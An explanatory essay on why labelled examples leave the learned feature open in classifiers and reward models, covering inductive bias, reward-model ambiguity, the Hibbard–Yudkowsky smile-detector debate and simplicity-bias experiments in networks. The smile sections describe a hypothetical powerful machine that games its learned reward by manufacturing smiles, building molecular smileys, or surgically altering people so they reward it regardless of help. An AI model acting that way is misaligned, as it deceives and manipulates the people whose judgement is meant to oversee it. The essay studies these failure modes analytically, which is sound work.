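# How Learned Classifiers and Reward Models Generalise from Labelled Examples

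## Why labelled examples leave the learned feature open

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to a category, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". A reward model takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a number that represents how good the answer is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model until its responses score highly.

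Classifiers and reward models learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by hand. Each example pairs an input with the trainer's answer, which may be a class, a score, or a verdict on which of two responses is better. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match these labels. In the process, the model learns to compute features, which are properties of the input that help predict the label. In a spam classifier, the presence of the word "lottery" and the number of exclamation marks could both be features.

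Trainers normally keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished model on them. A good score on these held-out examples shows that the model has done more than memorise, at least for inputs of the same sort. Once in use, a model may receive inputs that differ systematically from its training data, a change researchers call distribution shift. This happens, for example, when a school installs a spam filter trained on office mail.

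A label gives the correct answer for an example but not the reason for it. Suppose every spam message in a training set asks for money and comes from abroad, and no other message does either of these things. Then "asks for money" and "comes from abroad" predict the labels equally well. The one the trainer wants the classifier to learn is the intended feature. The other, which only correlates with the label in this data set, is a spurious feature. When several rules fit all the training labels but disagree on other inputs, the labels underdetermine the rule.

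### Eight objects and 256 categories

If each object is red or blue, a disc or a square, and large or small, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different objects. A category here is any set of these objects. Each object can be in or out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories. Most of them have no name, such as the one containing only the large red square and the small blue disc.

A trainer now labels four of the eight objects. The two red discs, large and small, get a "yes", and the two blue squares get a "no". These labels settle whether four objects are in the category and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 categories still fit. These 16 form the version space, the set of rules that fit every label so far. Eight of them include the large red square and eight leave it out, because the other three unlabelled objects can be included or left out in 2³ = 8 ways in either case. The same is true for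 each of the other unlabelled objects.

Four of the sixteen ignore size and are easy to put into words:

| Objects, large and small | Label | "red" | "round" | "red and round" | "red or round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red discs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| blue squares | no | no | no | no | no |
| red squares | none | yes | no | no | yes |
| blue discs | none | no | yes | no | yes |

The remaining twelve bring size in, as "red if large, round if small" does.

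The same reasoning applies beyond the toy example. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m labelled inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the labels, and at any unlabelled input exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer. In the toy example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 4, so 16 functions fit the labels and 8 of them give each answer at any unlabelled input.

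### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs a bias to generalise beyond its training examples. Suppose a learner treats every category in the version space as equally good and lets them vote on a new object. The vote is tied for every object outside the training set, so the learner can only repeat the four labels it has stored. Mitchell defined bias, as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, and the term is not a criticism. A bias can be a restriction (consider only rules about a single attribute) or a preference (take the shortest rule that fits). It can also be introduced by the design of the network or the format of the data, without being stated.

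Even with a bias, the labels may not determine which rule the learner adopts. If the learner can use only rules about one attribute, it has six to choose from: red, blue, round, square, large and small. The four labels rule out all but "red" and "round", which give opposite answers for every object the trainer has not labelled.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies Mitchell's point to comparisons between learning algorithms. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares the errors that algorithms make outside their training sets. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible true rules. This holds even between cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several methods on part of the data and keeping whichever scores best on the rest, and "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. For yes/no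 problems, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible rules.

This result depends on an average that treats each of the 256 categories as equally likely to be the true one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that the real world does not fit this assumption. Almost every labelling drawn uniformly at random is incompressible, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the list of labels can reproduce it, but real labels compress well. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections, and the labels shrank enough to reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that they were drawn uniformly.

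Ebtekar and his co-authors accept that useful learners favour simple rules but deny that past success can ultimately justify this preference. Finding out which biases work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. They also point out that "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a language for describing rules.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence demonstrates this last point in the section *Limitations*. Adapted to the eight objects, the demonstration replaces "red", "round" and "large" with three new attributes: whether an odd number of the old attributes hold, whether exactly one of "red" and "round" holds, and whether exactly one of "round" and "large" holds. The new description separates the eight objects just as well as the old one. But the odd-number rule, which was awkward to state with the old attributes, is now a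 single attribute, while "round" is now the awkward rule, true when an odd number of the new attributes hold.

The dispute over the theorem has limited bearing on which feature a network learns. Even if Goldblum and colleagues are right that real categories are simple, that is a good reason to reject "red if large, round if small" but not to favour "red" over "round", since both are equally short in everyday vocabulary. If one is easier for a network to learn, the cause is how the network receives and processes the input. Experiments are needed to determine which rules are easy for networks to learn (their simplicity bias).

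### Held-out data repeat the coincidence

Suppose the objects come from a factory that paints its discs red and its squares blue. The trainer trains a classifier on 800 of them and tests it on another 200. All four rules in the table score 100 per cent on the test. The test objects come from the same factory, so their colours and shapes are paired in the same way, and their labels eliminate none of the sixteen categories.

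Coincidences between features are seldom perfect in practice, but rare exceptions may not stop a classifier from learning the wrong feature, or reveal that it has. Suppose the trainer means "red", and one object in a thousand is a red square while the rest are red discs and blue squares. A classifier that uses shape, treating discs as red and squares as blue, is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that a test set of 200 contains no red squares is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the classifier is then used in a second factory, where half the products are red squares or blue discs, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a spurious feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

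Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, showed that the same thing happens with real networks and photographs. They trained several models to answer questions about images, such as whether a man wears glasses, while pushing the models to depend on different parts of the input. Three of the models gave identical answers on most of the training and held-out data, yet relied on different visual clues. They concluded that a trainer cannot use held-out scores from the same source as the training data to choose a model for data from another source without adding some assumption.

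A red square is a disambiguating example for "red" and "round" because the two candidate features predict different labels for it. When two rules predict the same label for every example, even ten thousand labelled examples leave the odds between them unchanged. But if the labeller errs one time in ten, a single red square marked "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "red" by nine.

The example contains that information, but a learner may fail to use it. For a learner without any bias, a label on the large red square cuts the version space from sixteen hypotheses to eight but leaves the label of the small red square as uncertain as before. A large network can also store one odd case as an exception and keep using shape for everything else.

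### Reward models learn differences

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a model that Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for language models,

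P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. If the two responses have equal scores, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A's score is 2 higher, its chance is about 88 per cent, and if it is 2 lower, about 12 per cent. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. Lowering the loss raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

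Only the gap enters the formula. Add to every score an amount c that depends on the prompt x and on nothing else:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding the same amount c to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions, because c cancels when two scores are subtracted. A model that scores two answers 3 and 1 predicts the same choice, with the same confidence, as a model that scores them 103 and 101, so no comparison between answers to that prompt can favour one model over the other. Since c can differ from prompt to prompt, a score of 5 for a medical answer and 4 for a poem doesn't show that the medical answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

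This particular ambiguity is mostly harmless. A lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model under the usual training objective. More generally, ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

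Features that vary together in the comparisons fail that condition. Suppose that in every training pair, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and people choose it 88 per cent of the time. Any score of the form a × accuracy + b × length fits perfectly as long as a + b = 2. Now suppose that in a new pair, response A is one unit more accurate than response B but one unit shorter. The model gives A an 88 per cent chance of being chosen if a = 2 and b = 0, 12 per cent if a = 0 and b = 2, and 50 per cent if a = b = 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point in its theoretical discussion of identifiability, where it states that comparing two scores is meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

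The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that pairwise choices alone cannot show how tastes differ within a group of annotators.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A learner can miss the intended rule because it has too few examples, because the labels are noisy, or because the intended feature and another feature are always present or absent together in the examples. Each cause needs a different remedy, so trainers who confuse the causes will spend money on the wrong remedy.

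The simplest problem is having too few examples. If the trainer had labelled only the large red disc and the large blue square, the rule "red and large" would also have fitted the labels. A few more objects from the same factory would include a small red disc, and its "yes" label would eliminate that rule.

When labels are noisy, it helps to have several people label each example. If five labellers each err independently one time in ten, their majority verdict is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they all mistake confident writing for correct writing, the majority verdict will repeat that mistake. "What the labellers approve of" then becomes another candidate feature, and it fits the labels better than the intended one.

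More objects and more careful labellers don't help when two features always occur together in the data. Skalse and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two reward functions produce exactly the same preferences over all possible courses of action, and "no amount of preference data can distinguish them". Colour and shape in the factory are a milder case, since a red square is possible, but until the source supplies one, the labels fit both features equally well. The trainer has to find or make an example that separates the features, rely on the learner's bias, or supply information other than labels.

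### Saying which feature the label tracks

A greengrocer teaches a new assistant to choose melons by holding them up one at a time and calling each "good" or "bad". The good melons are ripe, they have a yellow patch on the rind, and the greengrocer likes them. These features are of different types: the condition of an object, a pattern on its surface, and a person's opinion. A feature type is the kind of property that a label tracks, as distinct from the particular property. On ordinary melons all three features agree, but a ripe melon can have a pale rind, and a greengrocer who can't smell because of a cold may like an unripe one.

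A remark alongside the labels could greatly narrow the possible features. "I mean what it's like inside, never mind the skin" specifies the feature type but leaves the feature open, since sweetness and firmness are both conditions of the inside. "I mean ripe" specifies the feature itself. Either remark is a feature specification, which is any part of the training signal, beyond the label itself, that indicates which feature or feature type the label tracks.

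Teney and colleagues describe the same need in image recognition. To label a bird correctly in a street scene, a model needs the extra information that labels refer to the shapes of objects rather than background textures. They add that no single choice suits every task, because it would be sensible to prioritise colour or texture over shape for traffic signs or medical images.

The remark to the assistant works because the assistant already knows what "ripe" means. A model also has to connect the word to a feature. If it has only seen the word used with melons that were both ripe and yellow, the word could refer to either feature, so the original ambiguity remains.

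This raises two questions for any model that learns from labels. When several features fit the examples, what determines which one the model learns? And how much of the ambiguity can the trainer remove by also specifying the intended feature, or its type, in the training signal?

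## The smile detector: can a category be taught by examples?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very intelligent machines safe. Simple machines would learn from examples what human happiness looks like, and more powerful machines would take that happiness as their goal. Training a chatbot with a reward model has the same two stages, since people's labels train the reward model and its output trains the more capable chatbot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the machines would not learn the category Hibbard had in mind from the examples.

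### Happiness as a hard-wired value

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people. Hibbard thought such laws too ambiguous to rely on and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape what a machine wants. Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

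Hibbard also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that an intelligent mind connects simple signals to a model of the world. He argued that a baby first responds to touch, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich set of values about its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

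### Eleven labels and a molecular smiley face

The best-known version of the objection came five years later. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), imagines a recogniser with eleven training examples: three smiles with a positive label, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car with a negative one. The system then grows far more intelligent and meets eleven new things. Among them are two molecular smiley faces, which are smile-shaped objects of molecular size. At least two categories fit the training labels:

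| Items | Label | "human smile" | "smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
| 1 new smile | none | yes | yes |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |
| 2 new frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 molecular factories | none | no | no |

Yudkowsky then asks which of these categories the machine will adopt and which is correct. The first answer depends on how the machine generalises, and the second on what the trainer wants. Neither answer is in the data. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels and, as he puts it, no 65,537th bit to mark it as a positive example.

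The choice of negative examples affects which categories fit the labels. An earlier version of the example, in Yudkowsky's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), used dogs, cats, boats and a car as the negatives, with no frowns. "Human face" fits those labels as well as "smile" does. Adding frowns eliminates "human face", just as a red square labelled "yes" eliminates "round". But no photograph of a frown, a cat or a boat can distinguish a person's smile from the same shape made of molecules.

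A trainer who thought of molecular smileys could add some to the negative examples. But Yudkowsky argues that people don't think of every borderline case in advance, and that they may judge a new one by values that never affected any earlier label. In his example, a machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody who labelled those pictures would have had to consider the question. The verdict can also change with the task. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is painted.

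### What the number of categories proves

Yudkowsky supports the example by counting the possible categories. If each of the 65,536 pixels is either black or white, there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category can include or leave out each image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible categories. After a million labelled images, 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) categories still fit the labels. As with the eight objects, a learner with no bias could never generalise beyond the images it had labels for. Yudkowsky concludes that learning from labelled examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

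Critics have since replied that the count doesn't help predict what real networks learn, because networks don't pick at random from the categories that fit. Nearly all of those categories label new photographs no better than a coin toss would, so a network trained on cats and boats that picked at random would almost certainly fail on new photographs. Real networks do far better, and experiments with randomly labelled images have helped to explain why.

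This reply shows that we can't infer that a network will probably learn an unwanted category just because most of the categories that fit the examples are unwanted. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need that inference. He says himself that the machine's bias almost entirely determines which category it learns, and he worries that this bias may not match the user's intentions. The bias that makes networks good at recognising cats must still favour either "human smile" or "smile shape". Both are simple categories, like "red" and "round", so counting the disorderly categories gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

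### The tank detector that learned the weather

To show that a learner's bias can go wrong, Yudkowsky retells a story that circulated for decades in lectures and textbooks. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

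Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for one and concluded that the incident probably never happened. The versions he collected contradict one another on almost every detail. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how the film was developed, and another author blamed the angle of the shadows. None of the versions leads back to a report or a named team.

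Branwen traces the legend to the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to make the final reports secret. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that about fifty years earlier, at a talk on a tank-detecting network, he had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. In Branwen's reconstruction, the talk was about Kanal's system, people retelling the story turned Fredkin's suggestion into a discovery, and secrecy kept Kanal's group from publishing anything that would have corrected it. The suggestion may also have been wrong, since the group was already studying a processing step that removes overall brightness from an image.

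Branwen thinks a modern image network would be much less likely to make this particular mistake, because developers often brighten and darken the training images at random and usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million varied photographs. He accepts that the general problem is real, and mentions a classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark, but he thinks the legend misleads people about how serious it is.

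The story therefore has no value as evidence. It also illustrates Yudkowsky's worry poorly, because a new batch of ordinary photographs would reveal the tank detector's failure, whereas a recogniser that has learned "smile shape" would pass every test that uses pictures of people.

### Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky had also told the tank story in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. In it he quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built on it would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. On 5 June Hibbard (2006), also under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*, protested that he had never proposed to use the kind of network in the tank story. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, recognisers will read expressions more accurately than people do, and molecular smileys will not fool them. He objected to Yudkowsky's assumption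 that the recogniser would fail at distinctions "trivial to current humans". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario a contradiction because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy that still can't tell a smiley from a face.

In his answer of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of an empty forest by comparing pixels, but classifying them requires deciding which counts as positive. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and the same photographs and labels had given them a tank detector, they would have called that network stupid too. He argued that more computing power would not help, because a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

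Hibbard made his strongest argument in a message of 15 June. He accepted that the standard should be to classify things as people do, and argued that a capable learner can meet it. People encounter new cases all the time and agree about them well enough to understand one another. In his view, a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do will come to agree with them wherever a consensus exists, and people clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being.

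By then Hibbard had also changed the design. In a 2004 paper he had proposed a recogniser that never stops learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Separate processes would learn how to behave, reinforced by human happiness. On 7 June he disowned the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to argue against a stronger case, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning as they change.

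This reply deserves more credit than *Magical Categories* gives it. Yudkowsky had shown that eleven labels do not determine the category. Hibbard adds a learner that generalises much as people do and a continuing supply of new labels. If the machine requests a label for the first molecular smiley it encounters, that one label separates "human smile" from "smile shape", which another million photographs of smiling people could not do.

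Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 design, in which relatively simple machines learn the category and engineers then fix it in place. A more intelligent machine built around the resulting recogniser could know that a smiley is not a person and still pursue whatever the recogniser scores highly, because the intelligence and the faulty classification belong to different parts of the system.

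### Ordinary smiles and strange ones

The two men are often arguing about different claims, because "a machine can learn what a smile is" can mean three things. It can mean that a model recognises the smiles in ordinary photographs, that it classifies strange new cases, such as molecular smileys, as people would, or that its score stays accurate even when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest.

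Modern image-recognition networks routinely learn everyday visual categories from labelled examples, so neither the count of categories nor the tank legend proves that they can't. This success doesn't settle the case of the molecular smiley, because both columns of the table give the same answer for every ordinary photograph.

Evidence from strange cases now supports Hibbard more than it once did. In 2024 a critic of *Magical Categories* asked a large language model about the molecular smiley, and it gave the answer that Yudkowsky had expected a machine to miss. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about people and what they want, which gives them far more information than eleven labels would. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which he thought no set of training data could fully specify. The model's correct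 answer in a case he had chosen as hard counts against that view.

The model's correct answer is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. People had been discussing molecular smileys online for years, so its training text may have included both the example and the right answer. A correct answer in words also doesn't show what a separate recogniser would do if someone trained it on labelled faces and used its score as a goal. And the smiley is an easy case in that people agree about it. They often disagree about life support, and Hibbard promised a match only where a consensus exists.

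### Smiles that a machine manufactures

Even a recogniser that handles strange cases well can make a poor goal. For the sake of argument, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a machine whose concept of a smile covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it fixes a human face in a permanent smile and starts making copies. The recogniser correctly classifies each copy as a smile by Hibbard's standard, but smiles are no longer a good sign of happiness once something is manufacturing them.

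Searching for high scores also turns up errors that ordinary use would almost never reach. Suppose a machine has a million possible plans, and ten of them get the highest scores by faking happiness. A random test of 10,000 plans has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a fake. A weak machine that picks the best of 100 random plans will choose a fake about one time in a thousand. A machine that compares all million will choose a fake every time. The recogniser's error rate is the same in all three cases, at one per 100,000 plans. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes how this would look from outside. At first the machine makes people smile and the method seems to work, until the machine is clever enough to build smileys out of molecules.

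Better recognition alone does not answer this objection, and Hibbard later accepted part of it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he concedes that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his drawings shows a machine performing brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him.

Hibbard's repair is a system that learns a model of each person and uses it to rate possible futures by that person's current values. Let v_now be the person's values today and v_later their values in a possible future F. If the score of F is v_later(F), the machine can raise it by changing the person. If the score is v_now(F), the machine gains nothing from changing the person's values, because the score still uses today's values. Hibbard would update v_now regularly, so that machines don't hold people to the values of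 an earlier age. But v_now still comes from a learned model, which he describes as an approximation, and a thorough search may find futures that the model rates too highly.

More recent critics of Yudkowsky's argument also point to modern image generators, which produce convincing faces rather than crude caricatures. This is good evidence that networks can learn what faces look like, but weak evidence about what optimising for a face detector's score would produce, because a generator that imitates typical photographs is not searching for the highest-scoring picture.

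In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Leading chess programs now use trained networks to rate positions, and they search through enormous numbers of moves for the ones that lead to the best-rated positions. So a learned score can hold up under heavy optimisation. But a program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, gets corrections that a smile detector doesn't. When its search leads to a strange position that the network overrates, the game still ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the result gives the network a correct label to learn from. Happiness has no final score, so someone has to judge each strange case, and a powerful machine may be able to influence the judge.

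## Networks that can fit random labels but still generalise

The usual explanation for why image networks label new photographs well was that their design and the constraints added during training kept them from fitting arbitrary labels. In 2016 a team working mainly at Google tested this by training networks on random labels.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They first replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog", and they left the training settings unchanged. The parameters in the table are the adjustable numbers inside each network.

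| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

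The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time with ten classes, so they had learned nothing except the training set. Memorising the random labels took only modestly longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

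Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased. The networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the labels that didn't fit it.

### Why capacity does not explain it

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by capacity, roughly the variety of labellings that a class of rules can fit. A perfect score on 50,000 examples is unlikely to be luck if the class can fit very few labellings, so the rule should do about as well on new examples from the same source. But if the class can fit any labelling, a perfect training score is no evidence that the rule will do well on new examples. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best rule in the class matches random yes/no labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect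 match. For networks like those in the table it is close to 1, so the theory gives only a trivial upper limit of 100 per cent on their error.

A network doesn't have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d parameters to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. It uses n more to put a bend in the network's output just before each point, and the last n to set the change of slope at each bend, working from left to right, so that the output matches every label. CIFAR-10 images cropped as in the experiment have 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 parameters would be enough to fit all 50,000 training images. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

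Counting parameters can also understate a model's capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter but infinite capacity by the usual measure.

Regularisation doesn't explain the results either. The small Inception network reached 89.05 per cent test accuracy with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large parameters, and 85.75 per cent with neither.

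The same network, trained the same way, produced a useful classifier from one set of labels and a useless one from another. Its capacity was the same both times, so capacity can't account for the difference. Many functions fit the training labels, and generalisation depends on which kind training finds and whether the true labels come from a function of that kind.

### What a network computes before training

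In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed that most of the bias is present before training begins. They studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 rectified linear units (ReLUs), and a single output of 0 or 1. A ReLU outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

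The main experiment involved no training. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the parameters at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs, recorded the answers, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Each set of 128 answers is one function, and a few functions turned up often. If all functions were equally likely, there would be practically no chance of seeing any twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸), or 1/(88.7r), which is 1.1 per cent for the most common and 0.011 per cent for the hundredth. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, far more than anyone could sample, this formula implies probabilities spanning about 39 orders of magnitude.

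To measure complexity, they wrote each function's answers as a string, with the inputs in numerical order, and applied a compression method named after Lempel and Ziv. It cuts the string into "words", and a new word begins wherever the string stops repeating something earlier. With N₁ words when read forwards and N₂ when read backwards, the complexity is

K = log₂(128) × (N₁ + N₂)/2 = 7 × (N₁ + N₂)/2.

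A string of identical answers gets K = 7 by definition. The function that copies the seventh input produces 0101…01, which takes three words in either direction (one digit, the other digit, and the repeating remainder), so K = 21. An irregular string takes many more words.

Every common function had low complexity. The probability P(f) of a function f with complexity K(f) satisfied P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b are constants for the network, so the upper bound halves each time K(f) rises by 1/a. Some simple functions were also rare, which an upper bound allows. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, showed the same trend.

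These frequencies matter for trained networks if training amounts to a nearly random choice among the parameter settings that fit the labels. If functions A and B both fit, and random parameters produce A a thousand times as often as B, then training should also end at A about a thousand times as often. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the small network. They used random parameters to estimate how often training should reach each function, then compared the estimates with how often two training methods reached it. The results agreed closely, with some scatter. The researchers called the evidence promising but unfinished, partly because plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training networks in small steps, had failed to fit the labels in this task, so they had to use variants of it.

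### Weakening the bias

The 2018 experiments could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise, because there was no good way to change the bias towards simple functions and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which shares two authors with the 2018 paper. In networks built from S-shaped units, the bias weakens as the spread of the initial random weights increases.

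They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picked one of these functions uniformly at random scored at chance. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

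The bias towards simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found at a spread of 1. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^(0.1 × 80) = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. At a spread of 8, the network mostly produced complex functions, even though each of the simplest was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

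The function that the strongly biased network reached most often was usually simpler than the target, so a trainer who has a complicated rule in mind can expect the network to err by learning a simpler one.

Larger spreads also hurt networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. This evidence is less direct because those networks are too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They think training itself probably adds further biases, which may matter a great deal in large language models.

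### Do these results need a new theory?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that networks that can fit random labels still generalise because they have a soft inductive bias. Such a network can express almost anything, but it favours some solutions over others that fit equally well.

His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted by minimising the misfit plus a penalty of γ^j × w_j² on the coefficient w_j of each power x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on an equally large constant term. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is that line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without reducing the misfit. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and passes through every point. It can therefore memorise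 noise and still generalise from structured data, as the image networks did.

Wilson explains double descent in the same way. As researchers add parameters to a model, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which the model can just fit every training label, and then falls again. In his account, once the model is past that size, simple solutions take up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the labels, so training finds them more easily. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a draw fitted the labels and got results competitive with ordinary training. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the network rather than the training method.

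He also points to an old inequality that, unlike capacity, distinguishes true labels from random ones. Fix a code for describing rules before seeing the data, and suppose that the trained model takes K bits in that code. With n independent examples from one source, and with 95 per cent confidence,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With 50,000 training examples, a model that fits every label and can be described in 1,000 bits has an error of at most 8.3 per cent on new examples. If the description takes 100,000 bits, the bound rises to 83 per cent. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes carry about 166,000 bits of information, and a model that has memorised them must contain all of it, so its bound is above 100 per cent. Wilson reports that one group used a bound of this type to show that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters has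 an error of at most 16.6 per cent.

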